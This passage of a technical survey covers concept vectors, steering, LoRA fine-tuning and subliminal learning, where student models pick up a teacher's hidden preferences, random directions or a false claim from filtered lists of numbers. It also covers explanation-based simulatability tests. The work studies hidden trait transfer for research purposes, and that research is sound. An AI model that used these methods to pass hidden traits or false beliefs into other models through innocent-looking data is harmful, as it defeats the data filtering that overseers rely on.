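| Plain instruction | 55 | 6.9 |
| Both new words together | 82 | 4.1 |

The new word did better than LoRA on both concepts, but this result is less impressive than it looks. The model fine-tuned with LoRA sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which is why its average is so much higher than its median. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and concede that they didn't look for the best ones for LoRA. The repetition suggests that those settings suited LoRA badly.

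A plain English instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers and better for children's answers. Mistral therefore already had both concepts, and the experiment compared ways of eliciting existing behaviour. LoRA might well do better with a concept the model lacked, because it can change both the model's input and how the model processes it.

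## Fine-tuning a student language model

Fine-tuning changes a student's weights, so unlike a trained word, it could give the student an ability it lacked. It is the most direct text version of the AlphaZero test. Researchers fine-tune one student on a teacher's replies that carry the concept and a control student on the same number of replies that don't, then compare the two students on new prompts.

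Fine-tuning can also pass on things that nobody meant to teach. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that has no visible connection to the trait. Experiments on this effect have found that even a direction that doesn't represent anything can pass from a teacher's activations to a student's.

### Choosing replies or steering the teacher

Researchers can get replies that carry a concept in two ways. They can let the teacher answer normally and keep the replies that score highly on the concept vector:

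$$\text{keep } y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{if} \quad v \cdot \bar{z}(x, y) > \tau$$

Or they can steer the teacher while it writes and keep nearly everything:

$$y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x;\; h + \alpha v)$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the teacher's average activations over the reply, $\tau$ is a threshold, $h$ is the activations at the steered layers, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

The chess study is closer to the first method, because it used a vector to choose positions and did not change AlphaZero's answers. If the vector represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the chosen replies will mostly mention the bridge, and a person can check that they do. The drawback is that the method needs many replies to choose from. If one reply in 400 activates a typical sparse autoencoder unit, a researcher needs about four million replies to get 10,000 lessons, although prompts that invite the concept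 would greatly reduce that number.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use concept scores to control what a model learns from its training data. The score can be a unit's activation, a projection on a steering vector or the output of a probe. They mostly use it to stop a model learning something unwanted, for instance by removing high-scoring examples. To test their methods, they first trained traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence into Llama-3.1-8B by making 5% of the examples in each of two training stages show the trait. This induced every trait they tried. Control lessons in a teachability test therefore need careful screening, since a few stray examples of the concept could teach it to the control student too.

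A researcher can use steering to generate as many lessons as needed, on any subject. A steered teacher can also guide a student without writing the lessons. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the student writes its own solution to a problem, and a steered copy of the original model guides it by predicting each next token. The steering direction comes from comparing short, correct solutions with other attempts.

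Steering affects every word the teacher writes, including words that have nothing to do with the concept. A teacher steered towards a bridge and asked for a list of numbers may produce slightly different numbers than it would without steering. A student could learn from those differences without reading about a bridge.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025 that students do learn in this way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. The student starts as a copy of the same model and trains only on the numbers, without the instruction. After training,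 it says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23 to 38% of the replies and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They also found it when students trained on computer code or written reasoning, but mostly not when the teacher and student were different models.

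Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A simplified version shows why a shared start matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the student's weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's, and suppose the two are close together. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the direction towards the teacher is

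$$\Delta \cdot \left( \eta\, J^\top J \Delta \right) = \eta\, \| J \Delta \|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input. Imitating a teacher's numbers can therefore also make a student's animal preferences more like the teacher's. This argument doesn't work for a student with unrelated weights, because the difference between their weights is then little evidence of what either has learned.

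This does not yet explain why a preference for cats should come across so strongly, or why some animals transfer and others don't.

### A vector in the teacher and a vector in the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers, using LoRA of rank 8. The rank limits how complicated a change LoRA can make. For a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A second language model also removed lists with any possible link to cats, such as a 9 that might refer to nine lives.

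To find the teacher's vector, they ran the original model on the number prompts with the cat instruction and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations. To find the student's, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned student and the original model, both with the neutral instruction. The measure of alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{v_{\text{teacher}} \cdot v_{\text{student}}}{\|v_{\text{teacher}}\|\,\|v_{\text{student}}\|}$$

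The cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It rose steadily during training for every trait, but stayed at around 0.1 in a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Some of the alignment could have come from a shift common to all the instructions, so the researchers subtracted the average over all traits. Each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was typically almost unrelated to the vectors for other traits.

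To test whether the teacher's and student's vectors cause the preference for cats, rather than merely pointing the same way, Blank and colleagues intervened on both. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, with the cat instruction still in place, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they instead dropped the instruction and steered the teacher with the vector, the student acquired the preference. Steering the original model with the student's vector also made it favour cats. Returning the fine-tuned student to its original value along that vector removed more than half of the effect, but not all of it.

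They also tested a teacher that was fine-tuned, rather than instructed, to love cats. Its student chose cats only 19% of the time, even after nine rounds of training. Steering with the student's vector reproduced 58% of this preference, and removing the vector eliminated over 80% of it.

The student can lower its training loss by learning the teacher's vector, because the vector makes the teacher's numbers easier to predict. When Blank and colleagues added the vector to the original model, the average loss per token on those numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682. That is about a third of the reduction from giving the model the cat instruction itself.

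Whether the student's behaviour changes seems to depend on how well the teacher's vector steers the model. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.752 between how well the vector steered Qwen and how often the student named the animal after training. Steering failed to bring out four animals, including raccoons and frogs, and none of them transferred. Peacocks steered well but transferred only after ten rounds of training instead of two.

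With 16 animals, a correlation of this size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.9, so the relationship is probably real but could be fairly weak. It may also have a simpler cause, which is that a teacher with a strong preference produces both a good steering vector and a good student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a similar correlation in Pythia-160M, a small open model, but could no longer detect it after allowing for how strongly each teacher showed the preference. They compared teachers trained with different settings rather than teachers instructed to prefer different animals, so their result casts doubt on the explanation by Blank and colleagues without refuting it.

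### Students also learn vectors that mean nothing

In their most important experiment for teachability tests, Blank and colleagues used several kinds of vector to steer Qwen directly while it wrote lists of numbers, with no animals or instructions. Some vectors produced a recognisable style, such as pirate speech or concise answers. Two were meant to produce baby talk and Gen-Z slang but rarely did. Others were random directions, or units picked at random from a sparse autoencoder.

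Every student learned its teacher's vector, even when the vector was random. Within the first 1,000 training steps, each student's alignment with that vector exceeded 0.5. This can't be luck, because two unrelated random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero. But students only picked up a trait if their teacher's vector could steer Qwen towards a recognisable one. For example, a student trained on numbers from the pirate teacher might introduce itself as a pirate. Random vectors only shifted the students' activations in a meaningless direction.

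So a student's activations can move along the teacher's vector even if the vector doesn't represent a concept. A researcher who measured only this alignment would have counted the random directions as successfully taught.

The contrast in behaviour is less clear than it sounds, because a random vector has no trait to look for, and Blank and colleagues tested behaviour only for the named vectors. The students with random vectors had also learned something measurable, since they predicted new lists from their steered teachers better than the original model did. A better score on unseen outputs from the same steered teacher is therefore also not enough to show that a student has learned a concept. The difficulty is worst for the concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for, which have no human name. Testing for such a concept requires tasks where knowing it would lead to better answers,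 as it does in chess.

A test can also miss a preference that a student has learned but doesn't show in its replies. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to prefer owls and trained a fresh copy on numbers the fine-tuned model generated. They then trained another fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and continued for ten generations in three separate chains. With the system prompt used in training, the last students mentioned owls in 21% of their replies to questions about animals. With an empty system prompt, they mentioned owls in none of 180 replies, but their activations had still shifted along the owl direction on all 20 test questions. When the researchers steered the original model with one of these shifts, it mentioned owls even with the empty prompt, in 19% of replies on average over the three chains.

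One of their checks supports the warning about alignment. They subtracted one dolphin direction from another to make a decoy direction that should not represent any concept. The last students' activations had shifted about as much along the decoy as along a direction that distinguishes owls from dolphins, but steering with the decoy almost never produced an owl.

A related approach looks at the lessons before any training. Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as flattery. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, find them by contrasting replies with and without the trait. They also related how far training data lies along a trait's direction to how much the trait changes after fine-tuning. For $n$ lessons, one way to measure this is

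$$\text{projection gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{v} \cdot \left[ \bar{z}(x_i, y_i) - \bar{z}(x_i, y_i^0) \right]$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the trait's direction scaled to length 1, $y_i$ is the reply in the lesson, and $y_i^0$ is the model's ordinary reply to the same prompt. This is useful for a known trait, since it can warn that a dataset will make a model flatter its users. It can't show that an unknown direction is a concept. If researchers choose lessons that score highly on a random vector, the gap for that vector will be large too.

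### Where transfer weakens or disappears

Blank and colleagues found no clear transfer between different models. They trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo, another open model, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen, testing preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. No preference rose by more than 1.3 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher raised the preference for cats in a copy of itself from 2% to 68%, but in four Qwen students of other sizes, the change ranged from a drop of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.7.

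*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared start. On this view, the teacher links its biases to its numbers in an essentially random way, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can trace the numbers back to the bias. The results of Tang and colleagues make "requires" too strong. They ran thousands of students and counted how many preferred the target animal more than every control student did. These are some of their results for students trained on numbers:

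| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

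All of these effects are too common to be chance, so some transfer occurs between unrelated models. But it is usually tiny, and the medians leave out the students that showed no clear effect. The largest effects in Pythia tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general use of language.

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in ordinary lists with random draws that matched the biased teacher's lists only in these frequencies. The resulting lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so how much the frequencies contribute probably depends on the model.

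Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in three models when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA. Nief and colleagues got the same result, and found that the best LoRA rank depended on the animal, with 8 best for cats and 64 for eagles. But vectors can pass to a student under full fine-tuning even when animal preferences don't. In Blank and colleagues' direct steering experiment, full fine-tuning still produced an alignment above 0.3 for every trait, and some styles transferred, though less often than with LoRA.

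The other dispute is about plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The usual alternative, Adam, rescales the change for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning failed with plain gradient descent, even when the student reached the same training loss as with Adam. They traced the failure to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which drowned out the weak signal along the teacher's vector.

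In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got transfer with full fine-tuning and, separately, with plain gradient descent. They trained a vector to make the teacher say a chosen phrase, steered the teacher with it while it wrote lists of numbers, and fine-tuned students on 10,000 of the lists. Each student was a copy of its teacher. Steering the teacher worked better than giving it an instruction in all four models they tried, which came from different families. Plain gradient descent needed a far larger learning rate than Adam, for example 1,500 times Adam's in Qwen. Blank and colleagues had tried settings from other researchers who reported success and still saw no effect. Tang and colleagues later got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together, in Pythia-160M. The failures without LoRA or Adam therefore look like a matter of signal strength and tuning,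 although LoRA with Adam is clearly the easiest combination.

Morgulis and Hewitt also show that a student can absorb a lot without displaying it. Besides animals, they used phrases such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Fine-tuning raised the probability that students gave these phrases, but it stayed low. Yet the training numbers contained quite precise information about the vector used to steer the teacher. When the researchers froze the original model and trained a single vector on the same numbers, the result was close to the teacher's vector, and injecting it made Qwen repeat the false claim about Obama.

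None of these students learned anything that would pass a teachability test. Qwen already knew what cats and pirates were, so training on the numbers changed only its preferences and style. But the same hidden transfer could raise a student's score in a test of a real concept.

### The AlphaZero student and its teacher

The student in the chess study is an earlier checkpoint of its teacher, which makes the two networks closely related. Schut and colleagues did not report teaching a separately trained network, so applying the results on subliminal learning to chess is an inference.

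The derivation above describes almost the same situation. The student's weights are $\theta_0$, the teacher is the same network after more training, and $\Delta$ is the change in weights from that training, though this change is probably too large for the approximation to be accurate. Imitating AlphaZero on any set of positions should then make the student more like AlphaZero in general. A student could improve on a concept's positions partly for this reason, and a separately trained student would not get the same benefit.

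The random-position control addresses this objection well. The control students had the same origin and the same teacher, so training pulled them toward the teacher too, yet they improved less. If Schut and colleagues chose the control positions with a random vector, as their appendix suggests, the control also addresses the possibility that any direction would work.

However, the pull need not be equally strong in both groups. In the formula, its strength is $\eta \|J\Delta\|^2$, where $J\Delta$ is the difference between the teacher's output and the student's. The pull is therefore strongest on positions where the two disagree most, which is another reason to use control positions on which the student initially disagrees with AlphaZero just as often.

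Other evidence makes a hidden channel less likely to be the main cause. The chess lessons showed the moves that the concept called for, whereas the numbers contained no reference to cats. A student from early in training may also learn little through a hidden channel. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia checkpoints from different points in pretraining, using students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as the chess student did. Teachers from late in training passed almost none of their preference to students from step 2,000, although teachers from step 2,000 did pass theirs to late students. It is unclear which stage of Pythia's training corresponds to AlphaZero after 16,000 iterations.

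The control doesn't test whether the concepts would help a network with a different training history, because every student was an early version of AlphaZero. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. If chess concepts develop the same way, the students may have started with partly formed versions of them. The chess result is therefore good evidence that the lessons contained something specific to the concept, but weak evidence that an unrelated network could learn it.

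### Controls for a text version

Because students have also absorbed random directions, researchers should first train several control students on replies chosen or steered by random vectors, and require the concept student to beat them. Blank and colleagues used a strength of 40 for random directions and 150 for Shakespearean style, so their vectors may not have affected the output equally. It would be fairer to choose each strength so that the random and concept vectors change the teacher's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

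Using a student from another model family would avoid the problem of shared origin. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) has a suitable set-up. Teachers with a planted behaviour write replies that openly show it, and students with a different architecture learn from those replies by full fine-tuning. For each student, the researchers keep the checkpoint that shows the behaviour about as often as its teacher does. Some evidence suggests that transfer depends on the content of the teacher's output. Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next words. When they removed the names of animals from those words, almost nothing passed. But an unrelated student doesn't rule out every hidden clue. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model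 families through ordinary text that had been filtered to remove them.

Researchers should check that the lessons visibly show the concept, and run a second version that is the same except that the visible content is removed. *Imprinting* (2026) shows how to match lessons from different teachers. It uses over 16,000 science questions, keeps only those that every version of the teacher answered correctly at least once, and trains each student on one teacher's correct answers, so all the students see the same questions. Researchers should also check how many lessons remain after filtering. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-loving teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the share of each teacher's lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

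Finally, the test should use new tasks, with a different format and system prompt from the lessons. In one comparison by Nief and colleagues, a student named wolves 50% of the time with its training system prompt and 13% of the time with an empty one. A concept that appears only under the training prompt is of little use, although, as in the owl experiment, the student may still have it. The tasks must also require the concept, so that the student can't succeed by copying a style.

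Suppose researchers teach a concept to two students, one from the teacher's family and one from another. These invented scores are for new tasks that need the concept:

| Lessons | Same family | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the concept vector | 48% | 41% |
| The same, with visible content removed | 30% | 18% |
| Written with random vectors | 20% | 17% |

With random vectors as the control, the concept-specific gain is 28 points in the related student and 24 in the unrelated one. Without visible content in the lessons, the gains are 10 points and 1 point, respectively. About a third of the related student's gain may therefore come from traces in the teacher's wording, while the unrelated student seems to have learned nearly everything from the visible content. The 28-point gain would be much less convincing if the unrelated student had scored 19% after the full lessons, unless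 that student also failed to learn other concepts of similar difficulty.

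## Training students with explanations

Fine-tuned students usually learn from a teacher's replies alone. Their training data can also include explanations, such as written descriptions or highlights on the words that most influenced the teacher. Researchers have mostly used this setup to compare ways of explaining a model, but it can also test a concept vector that comes with a written label.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, introduce the idea with university admissions. An applicant can study past applications and their outcomes to predict an admissions committee's decisions. Any reasons the committee gave for those outcomes are useful if they help the applicant predict new decisions. A reason such as "we received too many applications" would not help.

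In their experiments, one student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another also gets an explanation with each lesson. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on $m$ new inputs without explanations. Their score is the simulation accuracy:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f_S(x_i) = f_T(x_i)\big]$$

Here $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the student's and the teacher's predictions. The value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's. Accuracy is measured against the teacher's predictions, not the true answers, so a student scores higher by copying the teacher's mistakes than by correcting them. The overlap in the chess study similarly measures how often the student's moves match the teacher's.

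The students get no explanations in the test because an explanation can reveal the answer. Suppose a method highlights the first tenth of a film review when the teacher calls the review positive, and the next tenth when the teacher calls it negative. A student that saw these highlights during the test could score 100% without learning how the teacher judges reviews. The choice of which words to highlight can therefore carry information, even though the words are already in the review. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) nevertheless shows its student highlights in the test, on the grounds that highlighted words contain no additional information.

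### Highlighted words

The main teacher was BERT, which Pruthi and colleagues had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared seven methods for finding the most important tenth of the words in a review. The methods often disagreed, with any two sharing only 11 to 49% of their highlighted words, compared with 10% for random choices. To use the highlights, the student learned to give those words more attention, which is the weight a model places on each word when combining information. These are some of the simulation accuracies for students of the same size as the teacher:

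| Highlights in the lessons | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Position code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| The teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The position code made students worse, so withholding the explanations worked as intended. The teacher's attention helped students most. LIME, a popular method that removes words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output, did not help.

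Explanations based on attention might have an unfair advantage here, because the students learned by adjusting their attention. So Pruthi and colleagues also tried an older type of network without attention, which learned to predict the highlighted words as a second task. With 4,000 reviews, highlights from the teacher's attention raised the network's accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so only 2.3 of the 7 points depended on which words the teacher's attention highlighted.

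The benefit also shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Highlights made by people gave students a gain of 6 points when they trained on 600 reviews and 2.9 points when they trained on 1,200. In a question-answering task, the gain disappeared by 16,000 examples. Explanations can reduce the number of examples a student needs, so a test that trains students on too many examples may miss the benefit.

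### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the design on 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each person studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's answers on 20 without them. The teacher was wrong about half of the reviews, so that people couldn't do well just by judging the reviews correctly. The groups scored 68% with highlights from LIME, 69% with highlights from attention and 75% with random words highlighted. None of the differences was statistically significant.

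The human study didn't reproduce the advantage of attention, but this is weak evidence that people and networks need different explanations. If the reported p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it exceeded ten points. The best highlights improved the BERT students by only two or three points, and those students trained on at least 1,000 reviews, compared with 40 in the human study.

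In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found better agreement between trained models and people. They trained models on the information people would see in a study, including explanations in the test. The tasks were to predict a model's output, to predict whether that output would rise if one feature increased, and to detect errors in a model's training data. When one explanation was significantly better than another for the trained models, it was also significantly better for people. They warn that smaller differences may not carry over, and they recommend using the method to choose what to test on people, not to replace human participants.

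### Explanations made for the student

If a student's score can judge explanations, it can also improve them. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained the explanation method itself to help a student learn. The teacher stays fixed. In simplified form, the two problems are

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \big[ L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(\theta, \phi) \big], \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L_{\text{sim}}^{\text{new}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big)$$

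The first problem is to train the student's weights, $\theta$, to match the teacher's answers ($L_{\text{sim}}$) and highlights ($L_{\text{expl}}$), with $\beta$ setting the importance of the highlights. The second is to adjust the explanation method's settings, $\phi$, so that the highlights help the student do better on new cases. Solving the first problem completely after every adjustment would take too long, so the researchers alternate between single steps of each.

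For film reviews, $\phi$ consisted of one weight for each of the teacher's 48 attention heads. After 500 lessons, students matched the teacher 91.5% of the time with the optimised highlights, compared with 81.7% without highlights and 83.0% with a plain average of the heads. Students given 2,000 lessons without highlights reached 84.8%.

The comparison somewhat favours the optimised method, because its highlights are adjusted using the teacher's answers on extra reviews that are not available to the other students. The formula printed in the paper adjusts the highlights on the test set, but the researchers had also set aside a development set and may have used that instead. With only 48 weights to adjust, the method could hardly have memorised the answers.

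Optimisation favours explanations that help this student, whether or not a person could learn from them. Fernandes and colleagues describe earlier optimised methods that sometimes highlighted only punctuation or common words, as a code for the answer. Such codes are useless when the student is tested without explanations, but the highlights could still suit the way a network learns and mean little to a person.

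The method's highlights are fairly similar to those people make. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they matched people's highlights in film reviews with a score of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average of all attention heads. Three volunteers also ranked the method's highlights on images as the closest to how they would explain the same decisions. But people did not have to predict the model's answers in either test. Researchers who optimised a concept's label or prototypes in this way would need to test the result on people, or at least on a different kind of student.

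### Written rationales

Explanations of a language model are often sentences instead of highlights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds using 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three target models answered both questions. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw the target's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exact matches:

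| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step rationale | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

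The influential sentences came from a method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. For Llama, random sentences added only 4.5 points, which suggests that the choice of sentence matters. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from influential sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while step-by-step rationales still added 17.9.

It is unclear how much of these gains comes from understanding the target model. The paper says that the judge sees the passage, but the prompts it prints contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the judge did not see the passage, a quoted sentence could have supplied facts it needed for the second question. This would also explain why rewording removed most of the benefit. In a printed example about a steam engine patent, the rewording keeps the facts that answer the first question but drops the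 mention of an earlier invention, which a second question might well be about.

As a control, Hong and Roth had the judge predict one model's answers using another model's rationale. These borrowed rationales added 16.3 to 22.8 points, averaging 19.6, while the target model's own rationales added an average of 21.5. Only about 2 points were therefore specific to the model that wrote the rationale. The rest probably came from information about the passage or the task, and Hong and Roth also conclude that information about the task accounts for most of the benefit.

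They then followed the design of Pruthi and colleagues and fine-tuned student models with 3 billion parameters on each target's answers, with or without its explanations. In the test, the students saw a new question and its passage but no explanation. Training on step-by-step rationales improved the students' match with Llama by 15.3 points and with Mistral by 3.3. Training on influential sentences or tokens changed the match by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. So the judge and the students both benefited from rationales, but only the judge benefited from the quoted evidence.

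This disagreement makes sense if a quoted sentence mainly supplies missing facts, because the trained students already had the whole passage. A rationale also demonstrates a way of working through a question that a student may be able to reuse. Even then, the student may not have learned how its particular teacher reasons. Training a student on one model's answers with another model's rationales would help to distinguish learning a reusable method from learning the teacher's own reasoning.

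Hong and Roth also calculate rank correlations between the judge's gains and the students', and find the strongest agreement for step-by-step rationales. These correlations are less informative than the gains themselves, because each rests on at most six numbers, from three target models and two closely related measures. They also show whether the two methods agree on which model's rationales help most, but not whether they agree on which kind of explanation is best. For Mistral, the explanations written after the answer improved the trained student by 4.3 points, slightly more than the step-by-step rationales did.

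### Language models as simulated learners

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing concept vectors. It explains text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography, through directions in the classifier's activations. It describes each direction by the five words that activate it most, or by a label that OpenAI's o1 model proposed. A language model reads which concepts count towards each class, and may also see examples of the classifier's decisions. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts.

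With real class names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini could classify the biographies without them. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with ones like "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. The methods for finding concepts ranked in much the same order across three language models. Sparse autoencoders did better than the condition without explanations, and two other methods mostly did worse. Plain lists of words worked better than o1's labels. The experiments with GPT-4o-mini covered 24,560 settings and cost about seven dollars. Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that the ranking would be the same with people.

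A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), makes the results with hidden names less convincing. It added a baseline in which each concept is the name of the predicted class, and this baseline beat every real method. For example, telling the student that Class_0 goes with the concept "surgeon" reveals what the hidden name stands for but not how the classifier decides.

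With real class names, the students hardly needed the concepts. Half the test texts were ones the classifier got wrong, so a student that always gave the true class would score 50%. Students that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means that they also matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. (Presumably, the same texts mislead both models.)

In a test of telling apart dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder produced a concept for dentists with the label "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another method offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that somebody is not a dentist. The first label seems far more useful, but average scores were 71.2% with both methods. Explanations helped more in a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance.

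The students in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. Three of the four students showed small gains, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Poché and colleagues recommend using several students, hard or new tasks, and a baseline that reveals the class names.

### Testing a concept vector with a label

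For a concept vector, the student would see a written label, some labelled examples, or both, and then predict whether a passage scores above a threshold on the vector. The written label is the same for every passage, so unlike a highlight, it doesn't reveal the answer for any particular one. But the student can learn from it which familiar idea to use.

Take the unit that responds to apologies that shift the blame. In a new invented test, half the passages shift the blame and half are sincere apologies. A student gets these scores:

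| Label | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| "Apologies" | 50% | 56% |
| "Apologies that shift the blame" | 90% | 91% |

The student scores 70% without a label, so it can learn something from the examples. The label "apologies" is too broad, and a student that relies on it will tend to mark every passage as positive. Someone who tested only this label would see a gain of 6 points and might conclude that the concept can hardly be taught, when the problem is how a person or model worded the label.

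With the accurate label, the student scores 90% before it sees any examples, which is good evidence that the label describes the unit. But the student must already have known the concept, and the examples raise its score by only one point. The plug-in check used with new words has the same limitation.

A more interesting result would be a label that helps little on its own but makes the examples much more useful. Suppose the student scored 55% with the label, 60% with the examples and 80% with both. The label might then be helping the student find the relevant feature in the examples. As a control, other students should get the same examples with labels taken from unrelated units. If the researchers fine-tune the students, they should also remove the label before the test to check whether the students can recognise the concept without it.

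The test should include passages where the label and the vector don't match. For example, if the label is "apology" but the vector doesn't respond to apologies in legal letters, a student that only follows the label will get those letters wrong, while one that has learned from the examples may get them right. Such passages will probably be common for a concept that people lack, because no label in ordinary words is likely to fit it well.
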